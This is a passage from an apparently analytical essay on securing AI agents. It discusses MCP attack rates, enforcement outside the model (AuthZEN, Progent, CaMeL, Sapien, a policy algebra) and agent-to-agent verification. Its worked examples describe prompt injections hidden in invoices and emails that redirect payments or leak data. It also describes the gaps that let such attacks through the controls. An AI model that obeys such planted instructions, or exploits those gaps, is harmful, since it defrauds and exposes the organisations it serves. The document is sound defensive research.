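The increase for attacks that spread between servers is plausible because text from every connected server goes to the same model. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the agent used only the malicious server, and 78.3% when it used that server and four others. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog also argues that risk depends on the mix of tools in a session. However, according to the post, an agent with unrestricted command-line access is just as exposed when that access is built into the host as when it comes through MCP, and MCP makes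 tools easier to combine.

This claim is weaker than Maloyan and Namiot's, and it seems more accurate for manipulated results. The model reads much the same text either way, so it is unclear why the protocol alone should nearly double the success rate. Maloyan and Namiot report keeping the tools, attack texts and prompts the same, but a difference in how the two setups presented the text may still have affected the results.

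They also propose an extension called AttestMCP, which adds certificates for servers, signed messages and a rule that the user must approve any flow of data between servers. With AttestMCP, the overall success rate fell to 12.4%, at a median cost of 8.3 milliseconds per message. The signatures probably account for only part of this fall, since a signed message can still contain an outsider's instructions. Maloyan and Namiot tested the effect of separating servers on its own:

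| Data flow between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Forbidding all flow stops most attacks but also prevents the agent from finishing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. AttestMCP uses the middle setting by default, but when Maloyan and Namiot compare it with a simple written instruction to the model, they use the 8.7% figure from the strictest setting. The middle setting may also do worse in practice if users approve requests without reading them.

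All these experiments used the 2024 version of MCP and models from that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack with the highest success rate, 67.2%, relied on sampling, which MCP's developers have since deprecated. The results are more useful for comparing defences than for estimating the risk to a current agent.

The same caution applies to MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark for misleading tool definitions. Acharya and Gupta describe it as 1,312 malicious test cases built around 45 real MCP servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model. Acharya and Gupta attribute this to the model's skill at following instructions, so a more capable model may not automatically be safer.

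There is less evidence about tool definitions that change after approval. Acharya and Gupta compared three benchmarks, MCPTox, MCP-SafetyBench and MCPSecBench, with their own list of 23 kinds of attack. They list only MCPSecBench as covering such changes, and only in part. They also compared 12 defences and found that none covered more than 34% of the list. Their own design combines access control, signed tools, information tracking and rules enforced while the agent runs. They claim "theoretical coverage" of 91%, which means the design includes some measure against about 21 of the 23 kinds of attack. The figure doesn't predict what share of real attacks the design would stop.

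The harm from a successful attack depends on what the connected tools can do. Acharya and Gupta cite a study by Stein that followed 177,436 tools in public repositories from November 2024 to February 2026. In that time, the share of tools that could change something in the outside world, rather than only read data, rose from 27% to 65%. This suggests that a misled agent can now do more damage, although a count of published tools doesn't show how many running servers accept calls from strangers.

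## Can the rules on what an agent may do be enforced outside the model?

An approved tool with an unchanged definition will still pay the wrong account if the agent sends it the wrong account number. To prevent that, something has to check each payment against the company's rules before the money leaves.

The simplest way to set a rule for an agent is to add it to the agent's standing instructions, such as "Pay only accounts in the supplier register". The model processes the rule in the same text as the supplier's invoice and will usually follow it. But it may make a mistake, or a hidden instruction in the invoice may lead it to treat the register as out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

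The company can instead put the rule in separate code between the agent and the payment system. The code compares the account number in the request with the register, and no wording in the invoice can change the comparison. The written instruction is still worth keeping, because an agent that follows it will make fewer requests that the code has to refuse. But the code gives no protection if the agent has its own key to the payment system and can use it to bypass the code.

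### One payment, from request to log

Suppose the procurement agent requests a payment of £4,200 to supplier 0382 for purchase order PO-1187. The enforcement point, here a proxy in front of the payment system, holds the call and queries the decision point, which decides whether to let it through.

The two components may come from different suppliers. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for the messages between them, which the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group finalised in January 2026. A query contains a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context:

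```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "procurement-agent",
                "properties": { "acts_for": "employee-4417" } },
  "action":   { "name": "create_payment",
                "properties": { "amount": "4200.00",
                                "currency": "GBP",
                                "account": "7731" } },
  "resource": { "type": "purchase_order", "id": "PO-1187" },
  "context":  { "time": "2026-10-26T07:35:00Z" }
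}
```

The decision point then applies the finance department's rule, which might look like this in pseudocode:

```
allow create_payment if
    the agent may act for this employee
    and amount <= the employee's approval limit
    and the order is open
    and account = the supplier's account in the register
    and already paid on the order + amount <= order total
otherwise refuse
```

Engineers call this attribute-based access control, because the decision depends on facts about the requester, the action, the resource and the circumstances. Now suppose that the invoice contains a hidden instruction with "new bank details", and the agent puts the attacker's account number in its request. The table compares the honest request with the hijacked one:

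| Check | Honest request | Hijacked request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent may act for employee 4417 | Yes | Yes |
| £4,200 is within her £10,000 limit | Yes | Yes |
| PO-1187 is open | Yes | Yes |
| Account matches the register (7731) | Yes | No, the request has 2096 |
| £0 + £4,200 is within the £4,200 total | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

The check works only if the facts come from a source that the agent can't influence. Many decision points store no facts and rely on the enforcement point to send them with the query. The enforcement point should therefore get the order total and the registered account from the finance system. If it copies them from the agent's message, an attacker who controls the agent can supply both the request and the facts used to check it.

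The decision point returns true or false and can add reasons. Gazitt and colleagues give an example with one reason for the administrator and a vaguer one for the user. This separation is useful with agents because the administrator needs to know that the account number failed, but a hijacked agent could use that detail to improve its next attempt.

If the decision point refuses a payment, the enforcement point blocks it and returns an error. In either case, the enforcement point should log the request, the facts the decision point used, the version of the rule and the result. Without the facts and the version, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the decision was right, because somebody may have changed the register since.

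AuthZEN does not standardise the language for writing rules, so a company that changes its decision point may have to rewrite its rules, but it can keep its enforcement points. NIST names AuthZEN as a way to make authorisation more granular, and Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0* adapts it for the Dutch government.

### A stale "allow"

The six agencies describe a company whose agent sorts customer-support tickets and calls back-end tools to look up accounts. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges thoroughly, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on cached authorisation decisions, so it can call sensitive account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. The company has also separated its agents poorly, so the attacker moves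 to the agents that handle billing and refunds, accesses data without authorisation and manipulates payments.

The decision point has to check the particular request, including which customer's account the agent wants to change and whether that customer has an open ticket. An attempt to change some other account would then fail, whatever the company had allowed at start-up. Checking a broad rule again, such as "the support agent may use account management", would not have helped, because the agent would still have had that permission after the attack.

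Some caching of decisions is reasonable for low-risk reads. The company should store each decision with the exact request it covers, let it expire quickly, and clear it when somebody changes a rule or withdraws a permission. It should make a new decision for every payment.

### Rules that last for one task

The finance department can write its payment rule once because payments are similar. A general office assistant may summarise email in one task and book a flight in the next, so any fixed rule broad enough to cover both would allow too much during each.

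Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a separate policy for each task, which ordinary code then enforces. The policy lists the tools that the agent may call and the inputs it may give them. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
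2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, sent to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes adding three tools for this.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the policy model restricts Slack messages to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

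The policy model might also follow the hidden instruction and propose adding email. Progent therefore passes every proposed change to a solver, a program that can work out whether the new policy would allow more calls than the old one. Progent applies a narrower policy automatically, as in step 3, but somebody or something must explicitly approve an expansion.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated tasks and attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share was 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. They report that the agent stayed about as useful in both. These 2025 results come from benchmark attacks, so they are better evidence that the design works than of the risk to a current agent.

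Much depends on who approves the expansions. The legitimate request for more tools in step 2 and the attack in step 4 both came from the text of an email. Automatically refusing every expansion would stop the attack but also prevent the agent from finishing the task, while automatically approving them all could let the attack succeed. Progent can also send the decision to a person, which was needed for only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests.

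*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent controls only tool calls, so it does not address attacks on the agent's written answers. In the example, the policy limits who receives the Slack message but not what it contains, so the hidden instruction could still make the agent include a false claim or a harmful link in the summary.

### Tracking where a value came from

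CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits how untrusted text can influence a task. One language model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from the untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

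A plan for paying an invoice might look like this:

```
invoice = read_invoice("supplier-0382")
amount  = extract("total due", invoice)
account = extract("account to pay", invoice)
pay(account, amount)
```

A hidden instruction in the invoice can't add a step that emails the contract archive to a stranger, because the planning model never reads the invoice. But the instruction can still make the second model return the attacker's account number, so separating the two models isn't enough.

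*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter handles this by labeling every value with its sources and permitted readers, then checking those labels against a policy before each tool call. A policy for `pay` could block any account number that came from an invoice, so a working plan would have to take the number from the supplier register. A policy for email could block sending a contract to anyone who isn't one of its permitted readers.

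The interpreter keeps the labels outside the models, so if the second model paraphrases an invoice, the interpreter can still label the result as coming from that invoice. This avoids a weakness in schemes that rely on a model's own reasoning to preserve a label. The labels also allow finer control than a network filter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a hijacked agent that sends sensitive data in a plausible message from a sandbox that permits outgoing email.

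According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, with task performance comparable to an unprotected agent's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to multi-agent systems, predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

That is plausible when a task fails because the model wrote a bad plan, but less so for Alice's to-do list. The steps are in the email, and CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner, so even a better planner couldn't read them.

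FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tries to hide fewer tool results from the planner. In a simple labelling system, one untrusted web page taints the whole conversation, and the agent loses access to sensitive tools for the rest of the task. FIDES leaves a tool's result in the conversation if doing so would not make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. Otherwise it stores the result in a variable, which the planner can pass to another tool without reading it.

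FIDES can also let a model inspect a variable while restricting the form of its answer. For example, it could allow the model to answer only yes or no when checking whether the invoice total matches the order. An attacker might still cause the wrong answer, but can't use it to pass along an account number or a new instruction.

All these designs need a correct policy and a sound interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the use of Python because several of its features make plans hard to analyse before they run and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. *CaMeLoT* proposes adding temporal logic, a formal way to state what must happen and in what order, so software can check a plan in advance.

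### Should a language model decide?

In Progent and CaMeL, language models help to write the policy or the plan, but ordinary code decides whether to allow each call. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) gives that decision to language models. Its system has specialised agents for matters such as identity, certificates, threats and device health. Any of three core agents can refuse a request outright. If none does, the system averages the agents' trust scores, weighted by each agent's stated confidence, and allows the request if the average reaches a threshold.

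They tested it on 160 synthetic requests from a simulated military network, half of which it should have allowed. They also wrote the same policies as fixed if-then rules:

| | Language-model agents | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 95% | 100% |
| Forbidden requests allowed | 3 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Permitted requests refused | 5 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Time per decision | 45.67–134.32 seconds | 0.0007 seconds |

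The shorter time is for a request that a core agent refused, and the longer is for one that needed all the invoked agents. At the longer time per request, an agent that made 30 permitted calls during a task would wait 67 minutes for decisions. The researchers ran the model without a graphics processor. They expect it to be much faster with one but haven't tested this.

The accuracy figures slightly favour the fixed rules, which scored 100% because the test contained only cases they anticipated. Roy and colleagues argue that agents would handle new threats better and could apply a changed policy without anyone rewriting code. That may be true, but this test can't establish either advantage.

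The three wrongly allowed requests are more worrying than the overall error rate suggests, because an attacker can keep trying. If each reworded attempt independently had a 3.75% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is about 53%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but an attacker could also choose the wording carefully. The tests did not include prompt injection, even though the agents read request details that an attacker might influence.

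They say that a compromised agent can block access but can't grant it alone. But all the agents use the same model, so text that misleads one may mislead the others. Averaging the agents' scores can also hide a warning. In their example of a permitted request, four agents each give a trust score of 1.0, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. If the agent that checks the device's health instead gave a score of 0, with its confidence still at 0.70, the confidence-weighted average would fall to 2.60/3.30, or 0.79. This is too low for their high-sensitivity zone, which requires 0.85, but high enough for a zone that requires 0.70.

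A fixed rule should therefore make the final decision on payments. A language model could still refuse requests that the rule allows, or send unusual ones to a person, so its mistakes would cause delays without granting access. The six agencies recommend a similar arrangement, in which a second agent checks new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out.

### Proving that a request satisfied the rules

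An outside vendor may want evidence that the procurement agent's request satisfies its employer's policy, but the employer may not want to reveal its spending limits. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof for such cases, which is a cryptographic method of proving that information meets a condition without revealing the information.

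The agent sends the proof with a public statement. The statement contains the agent's identifier, hashes of the request and its context, the policy version, a single-use number and a time. The proof should be valid only if four conditions hold together:

```
valid = BindPrincipal AND BindRequest
        AND BindContext AND SatisfyPolicy
```

The first three tie the proof to this agent, this request and these circumstances, and the fourth requires the request to satisfy the policy. The gateway that receives the proof separately checks that the time is acceptable and the number is unused, which prevents replay.

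Even a valid proof doesn't establish that the agent carries out the approved request. Suppose the agent proves that it may pay £4,200, the gateway accepts the proof, and the agent then submits a payment of £9,000 by another route. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish three kinds of binding:

| Binding | What it establishes | In their prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | This agent made the proof | Yes |
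| Request | The proof covers this request | Yes, for a whole plan |
| Execution | The system carried out the same request | No |

The proof can't supply the last one, because the agent creates the proof before anything happens. They suggest adding evidence from the machine that carries out the action, such as attestation or a signed receipt. An enforcement point that checks a request and then forwards that exact request would close much of the gap without new cryptography. The circumstances can also change between the proof and the payment, for example if somebody closes the order.

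The prototype took about 352 milliseconds to create a proof and 309 to verify it, including program startup. It doesn't implement the context condition, and nobody has independently audited its cryptographic circuit. The researchers reasonably present it as evidence that parts of the idea are feasible. They also warn that if a policy is written wrongly, a valid proof of compliance with it still produces a wrong decision.

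A company doesn't need to hide its policy from its own payment system, so a signed decision from a trusted decision point would be simpler there than a zero-knowledge proof. These proofs make more sense between organisations that don't want to show each other their records.

### When a person has to approve

Some requests should need a person's approval even when they satisfy every rule. The six agencies give resetting a system and deleting critical records as examples. They say designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, and must not leave that decision to the agent. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could classify its own request as routine.

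The enforcement point can also check whether a payment has been approved. It holds the payment, shows the approver the payee and the amount, and stores the answer with a hash of that request. If the agent later changes the amount, the hash no longer matches and the approval is invalid.

Human approval works only if people read what they approve. The habit of clicking "allow" without reading, which NIST calls consent fatigue, also undermines the accountability that approval is meant to provide.

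NIST mentions "flight plans", which AI model providers are developing, as one way to reduce the number of approval prompts. A person approves a plan before the agent starts. For the supplier's invoice, the plan might be to read the invoice, read purchase order PO-1187, and make one payment of up to £4,200 to the registered account. The enforcement point would allow calls that match the plan and send any others back to the person.

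An agent that handles 50 such invoices a day, with 12 calls for each, would produce 600 prompts if somebody had to approve every call. Approving one plan per invoice would reduce that to 50, plus one for each departure from a plan. Even 50 may be too many to read carefully, so the company could check routine invoices against the payment rule alone and require a plan only for larger ones.

Flight plans suit predictable tasks. When the agent works out the steps as it goes, the approver has to accept either a vague plan or frequent interruptions.

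### Who writes the rules and finds the mistakes?

The enforcement point will apply a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Sandjaja, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Zero-Trust Distributed Networks*, find no clear rules on who is responsible for a zero-trust system's policies or accountable for flaws in them. They say that AI tools now produce many policies, and cite researchers who used a language model to write access rules from international security standards but still wanted people to audit the results.

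For the procurement agent, the finance department should probably own the payment rule, because it knows what a proper payment looks like. The security team can turn the rule into code and test it. The agent's developers shouldn't be able to change the rule alone, since they are under pressure to make the agent finish its tasks.

Mistakes that block legitimate work are easy to find because somebody complains. If a payment rule omits a new supplier, the agent can't pay it, and the supplier will call to complain. A rule that allows too much causes no complaint until someone misuses it. It is therefore better to refuse anything that no rule covers, since many omissions then show up as blocked work.

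The company has to search deliberately for rules that allow too much. It can keep a set of sample requests, including known frauds, with the right answer for each, and run them whenever somebody changes a rule. It can also apply the new rule to last month's requests and review every decision that differs. AuthZEN's search functions can also list everyone who may perform an action on a resource. An unexpected name on the list for PO-1187 would point to a mistake before anybody used the permission.

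Formal verification is stronger than testing examples because it checks a model of the policy against stated requirements in every case the model covers, but somebody still has to think of the requirements. Sandjaja and colleagues demonstrate this kind of verification with a tool called UPPAAL.

The payment rule in the pseudocode above has this kind of omission, because it compares amounts but ignores the currency in the request. A request to pay 4,200 Kuwaiti dinars, worth more than twice as much as £4,200, would pass every check. The tests would not reveal the omission if all the sample requests were in pounds.

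## Can a series of permitted actions still add up to a forbidden result?

The finance department can fix its payment rule by adding a line that checks the currency. It is harder to write a rule against a failure in which each request is acceptable on its own.

### The summary that reached a rival

Suppose the procurement agent may read the department's supplier contracts, write summaries and email registered suppliers. Supplier 0382 charges £12 a unit for packaging. Its rival, supplier 0519, charges £10, and 0519's contract requires the company to keep that price confidential. An employee who is about to renew 0382's contract tells the agent to write to the supplier and explain how its price compares. The agent makes four requests:

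| Request | What the check establishes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read 0382's contract | The employee and the agent may both read the department's contracts | Allow |
| Read 0519's contract | The same | Allow |
| Save a summary of the two | The agent may write to the department's folder | Allow |
| Email the summary to 0382 | 0382 is a registered supplier, and the address matches the register | Allow |

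The other checks also pass, even though 0382 now has its rival's price. The agent's certificate is genuine, its token identifies the employee, the tool definitions match their approved hashes, and neither contract contains a hidden instruction. A monitor for unusual behaviour might also miss the problem, since the agent reads contracts and emails suppliers every day.

### Why the checks missed it

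The argument that such checks are not enough has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Access rules judge one request at a time.
2. Some harms depend on the sequence of requests, not on any one of them.
3. Therefore, checks on single requests can't exclude those harms.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, put the first premise formally. They treat a policy as a function that estimates how likely an action is to break a rule:

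```
policy(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared records) = 0 to 1
```

The path is the list of steps the agent has already taken, and the shared records cover what other agents have done. Access control as commonly practiced is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. But access rules can also use history, and the payment rule already uses one fact about the past, the amount paid so far on the order.

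Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a database is harmless, but reading it and then sending an outside email may leak the data. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gradually lowers the priority of the part of a 5G network reserved for public safety. Each change passes its own check, but together they make the network miss a mandatory recovery time. Attackers can also build such sequences deliberately. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the STAC project reported success rates above 90% for attacks made from chains of individually harmless calls.

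The company could have prevented the leak with a check on single requests, by forbidding all email to suppliers. But this would also have blocked harmless emails. For example, the agent often sends supplier 0382 summaries of that supplier's own contract. A rule that considers only the sender, the tool and the recipient has to treat these summaries and the harmful email the same way.

### Would a finer rule on the email have been enough?

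The two emails differ in their text, so the company could have checked the text of each email to a supplier and refused any email that included another supplier's price.

To apply it, the enforcement point has to recognise such a price. It could search for "£10", but £10 might also be 0382's own delivery charge, and the search would miss a sentence such as "Your price is 20% above the lowest we pay." Supplier 0382 charges £12, so it can divide by 1.2 and get £10.

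A reliable rule would therefore need several facts from outside the email:

- which contracts the agent has read, including in earlier tasks if it kept notes;
- which supplier each contract belongs to, and what it requires the company to keep confidential;
- whether anything in the email came from those contracts.

Systems that track the origin of data, such as CaMeL and FIDES, can supply some of this. The reply is therefore right that the leak should be stopped at the email. But the finer rule depends on a record of earlier steps, so it is no longer a check on a single request in the sense of the first premise.

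A stronger reply is that the agent had too much access from the start, but the employee asked for a comparison, which requires both contracts. If the employee had only wanted a renewal letter, the company could have issued a token for 0382's contract alone, and the agent would never have had the rival's price. Where this kind of ordinary least privilege is possible, it is simpler than tracking the agent's history.

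### Checking the whole trajectory

Lotfi and colleagues (August 2026) want systems to verify that everything an agent does and observes during a task (its trajectory) stays within limits set by law, technical standards or the organisation's own policy. In the example, the limit might be that no supplier receives information from another supplier's contract.

This self-described vision paper sets out eleven research directions but contains no working checker or experiment. Its discussion of what existing tools lack is more useful. Many runtime guards don't account for how a situation develops over a long task, and tools that turn written standards into formal rules can't guarantee that the rules are complete or faithful to the standard.

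Other researchers have built systems that enforce rules about sequences. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks the order of tool calls while the model is still writing them. In *MENTOR* (2026), a rule can also make later calls depend on what an earlier tool returned. A rule of this general kind for the contracts might be:

```
after read_contract(supplier = X):
    never send_email(supplier = Y) unless Y = X
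```

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, tested a system that writes such rules for each task. As in Progent, a language model writes the policy from the user's request and ordinary code enforces it. If the employee asks the agent to send 0382 a summary of its own contract, the policy might look like this in a simplified form of Sapien's notation:

```
read_contract(supplier="0382")@contract
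  . send_email(supplier="0382", body=PREDICATE(is_summary))
```

The dot means "and then". The `@contract` label stores what the agent read, so that `is_summary` can use a language model to check whether the email summarizes it faithfully. The policy has no step for reading 0519's contract, so Sapien would block that request.

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task. Their security test did not use live attacks. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy left any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The table shows the share of attacks that each method ruled out:

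| Benchmark | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (949 attacks, four models) | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon (212 attacks, one model) | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The test is demanding because it assumes a fully hijacked agent, although the researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves. On AgentDojo, agents using Sapien finished only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien instead of 548, mainly because of the time spent writing the policy.

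The attacks Sapien didn't rule out are more relevant to the contracts. On each benchmark, more than 80% of these attacks depended on the meaning of text, usually text the agent itself wrote. To allow the employee's actual request, a Sapien policy would have to permit both reads, and only a language model's judgment of the email would protect the rival's price. In their test, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could defeat every such judgment.

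### An algebra for combining policies

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, also published in August, take a different approach. They give exact rules for combining the restrictions that apply along an agent's path. A policy state has seven parts:

| Part | How two states combine |
|---|---|
| Security profile, from Low to Very High (p) | Take the stricter |
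| Permitted tools (T) | Keep only those in both |
| Permitted data and memory (Θ) | Keep only what is in both |
| Remaining budget (B) | Take the smaller |
| Duty to save usable output before the budget runs out (Q) | Take the stricter |
| Need for human approval (h) | Require it if either does |
| Evidence to record (E) | Record everything that either requires |

In symbols, with ⊔ for "the stricter of":

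```
state 1 ⊗ state 2 = (p1 ⊔ p2, T1 ∩ T2, Θ1 ∩ Θ2, min(B1, B2),
                     Q1 ⊔ Q2, h1 ∨ h2, E1 ∪ E2)
```

None of the seven parts records what the agent has already read. To use the algebra on the contracts, the company has to add a step that Tripathi and colleagues don't describe. It gives each contract its own policy state, and combines that state with the agent's when the agent opens the contract. It also treats email to each supplier as a separate tool. Suppose each contract permits email only to the supplier that signed it, and leaves the other six parts as they were. The permitted tools then change as follows:

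```
At the start:           {read, summarise, email-0382, email-0519}

Opens 0382's contract:  ∩ {read, summarise, email-0382}
                        = {read, summarise, email-0382}

Opens 0519's contract:  ∩ {read, summarise, email-0519}
                        = {read, summarise}
```

The agent can still write the comparison for the employee, but the enforcement point blocks the agent from emailing it to 0382. Opening the contracts in the other order, or opening one of them twice, would not change the result.

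Tripathi and colleagues prove two general properties of combining states. First, it never adds a permission, because every tool in an intersection was already in both sets. Second, the result is the least restrictive one that respects both contracts. In this example, 0382's contract rules out `email-0519` and 0519's rules out `email-0382`, so `read` and `summarise` are the most that can remain.

The same rule applies when one agent calls another. If the procurement agent passes its summary to a mail agent that has never opened a contract, the mail agent can use only the tools that both agents have, so it can't email the suppliers either.

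The proofs assume that the system has the right facts. If somebody has filed 0519's contract under 0382's name, the algebra will permit the email. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge this and trace most of the failures in their test to mislabelled documents, incomplete tool descriptions and similar errors.

That test compared the algebra with ordinary role permissions and tool lists on 1,936 actions:

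| | Roles and tool lists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or held | 565 of 842 (67.1%) | 798 of 842 (94.8%) |
| Safe actions stopped or held | 23 of 1,094 (2.1%) | 46 of 1,094 (4.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The 94.8% combines three outcomes. The system refused 619 of the unsafe actions, or about 74%, sent 121 to a person, who might have approved them, and redirected 58 towards saving some output before the budget ran out. The researchers also built the workload themselves and counted an action as unsafe if it broke one of their own rules, so the figures measure how well the software follows the algebra more than how much harm it would prevent.

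The algebra caught all 104 attempts to escape restrictions by calling a less restricted agent, and such an escape is a real failure caused by the sequence of actions. But Tripathi and colleagues report nine scenarios, and none is a leak assembled from permitted reads, so the contract example remains untested.

### What it costs to keep track

Suppose the agent reads 0519's contract on Monday and saves some notes. On Thursday, in a new task, it uses the notes to write to 0382. A Sapien policy covers one task, so Thursday's policy would contain no record that the agent had read the contract. The company would have to store the restriction with the notes and apply it whenever an agent opens them.

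If a different agent writes the email, the two agents also need a shared record. Kaptein and colleagues warn that when many agents update such a record at once, a delay may let a violation through. If the record is unavailable, the company must either stop its agents or let them run unchecked. The log of each agent's path also contains the confidential material it is meant to protect, so it needs its own access controls. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing this kind of system.

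Restrictions also accumulate. After opening two contracts, the agent in the example can't email either supplier, even to ask about a delivery date. An agent that opens many contracts to compare prices may end up unable to email anyone. The algebra gives the least restrictive result, but this doesn't solve the problem because each restriction comes from a contract the agent did open. The company could start a fresh copy of the agent, without the notes, for each supplier. It could also have a person release individual emails, but reviewers may soon stop reading them.

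Policies that give scores can together block an action that none of them would block alone. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores by calculating the chance that an action breaks at least one policy, treating the policies as independent. If ten policies each give an email a 5% chance of being a violation, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which might be enough to block it.

The hardest work to reduce may be deciding what the agent was supposed to do. The employee asked it to explain how 0382's price compares. Buyers often tell a supplier that somebody else is cheaper, and 0519's confidentiality clause may or may not allow this if the buyer leaves out the figure. Lotfi and colleagues focus on settings where a written standard defines acceptable behaviour, such as telecommunications and hospital care. A purchasing department may have only a contract clause and a manager's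 habits. Sapien doesn't fill this gap, because a vague request such as "handle my inbox" produces a broad policy.

### Authenticated, sandboxed and still dangerous

*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, an article in the newsletter Agentic Mesh, criticises Anthropic's May 2026 security guide for agents. The article accepts the guide's advice on identity, sandboxes and approved tools, but argues that these controls don't establish whether a particular action belongs in the current task. An agent in a finance department could satisfy all of them and still move money or change records when it shouldn't.

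Anthropic appears to accept much of this. Its guide, as quoted in the article, says that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". The disagreement is mostly about what to add. The article proposes a short-lived grant for each operation, specifying the requester, agent, task, permitted action and limits. A separate program would check the grant before carrying out the operation. In the contract example, the grant might permit one email to 0382 with a summary of 0382's contract. That would stop the leak only if the program could trace where the summary came from, which would require the same record of earlier steps.

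The article also cites the programmer Simon Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The procurement agent has all three. The company could remove the agent's email access while it compares contracts and have an employee write to the supplier. This is cruder than tracking the agent's path, but it doesn't require a record of its earlier actions.

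The reply to the critics is that the older controls still limit the damage, as the article acknowledges. The procurement agent could email only registered suppliers, so the price reached one competitor and not the public. Its permission to read contracts did not allow it to make payments. The log records which agent sent the email, for whom, and which contracts it had opened, so the company can tell 0519 what it disclosed.

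In Sapien's tests, a list of permitted tools with no memory of earlier steps ruled out most of the AgentDojo attacks but only about a third of those on Toolathlon, where the attackers' goals mostly required tools that the task also needed. The contract leak is closer to the Toolathlon attacks, because the agent needs to read contracts and write to suppliers to do its job.

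## How can agents verify one another?

An agent often acts on what another agent tells it instead of reading the records itself. Suppose a warehouse agent reports that all the goods on purchase order PO-1187 have arrived, so the procurement agent pays the £4,200 invoice. If the report is false, the company has paid for goods it doesn't have, even though the payee, the amount and the order all satisfied the payment rule.

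### What a signature settles

Agents work together in a few common arrangements. A coordinator may split a task among worker agents and combine their results. Agents may also work as peers, as when a company's purchasing, warehouse and finance agents ask one another questions directly. A company's agent may also deal with another organisation's agent, such as a supplier's order agent, whose model, instructions and logs the company usually can't inspect.

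In each arrangement, the receiving agent needs to know more than where a message came from. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Communication Networks*, point out that a network address doesn't show which agent is acting, for whom, under what authority or for which task. If the sender signs the message with its private key, the receiver can answer some of these questions:

| Question | Does a valid signature settle it? |
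|---|---|
| Who sent the message? | Yes, if the receiver knows whose key it is and nobody has stolen the key |
| Has anyone altered it? | Yes |
| Is it an old message that somebody has sent again? | Only if the sender signed a time or a single-use number with it |
| May the sender ask for this? | No, that depends on the receiver's rules and on any authority delegated to the sender |
| Is the content true? | No |

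The warehouse agent's signature would still be valid if the agent had misread a delivery note or followed a hidden instruction. So the payment system has to check the warehouse's own delivery records to find out whether the goods arrived.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS for all calls between agents "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender can't later deny sending a message. Mutual TLS doesn't quite achieve this. It authenticates both ends of a connection but protects the messages with keys that both ends hold, so the receiver could have written any message in its own log. It also covers only one connection. If the warehouse agent sends a report to the procurement agent through a coordinator, the procurement agent can verify only that the coordinator sent it. The warehouse agent can fix both problems by signing the report, provided the coordinator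 forwards the original and not a summary.

Within one company, the receiver can look up the sender's key in a central register. The six agencies advise refusing any agent or key that isn't in the register, and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. Verification is much harder when the sender belongs to someone outside the company.

### First contact through Agent2Agent

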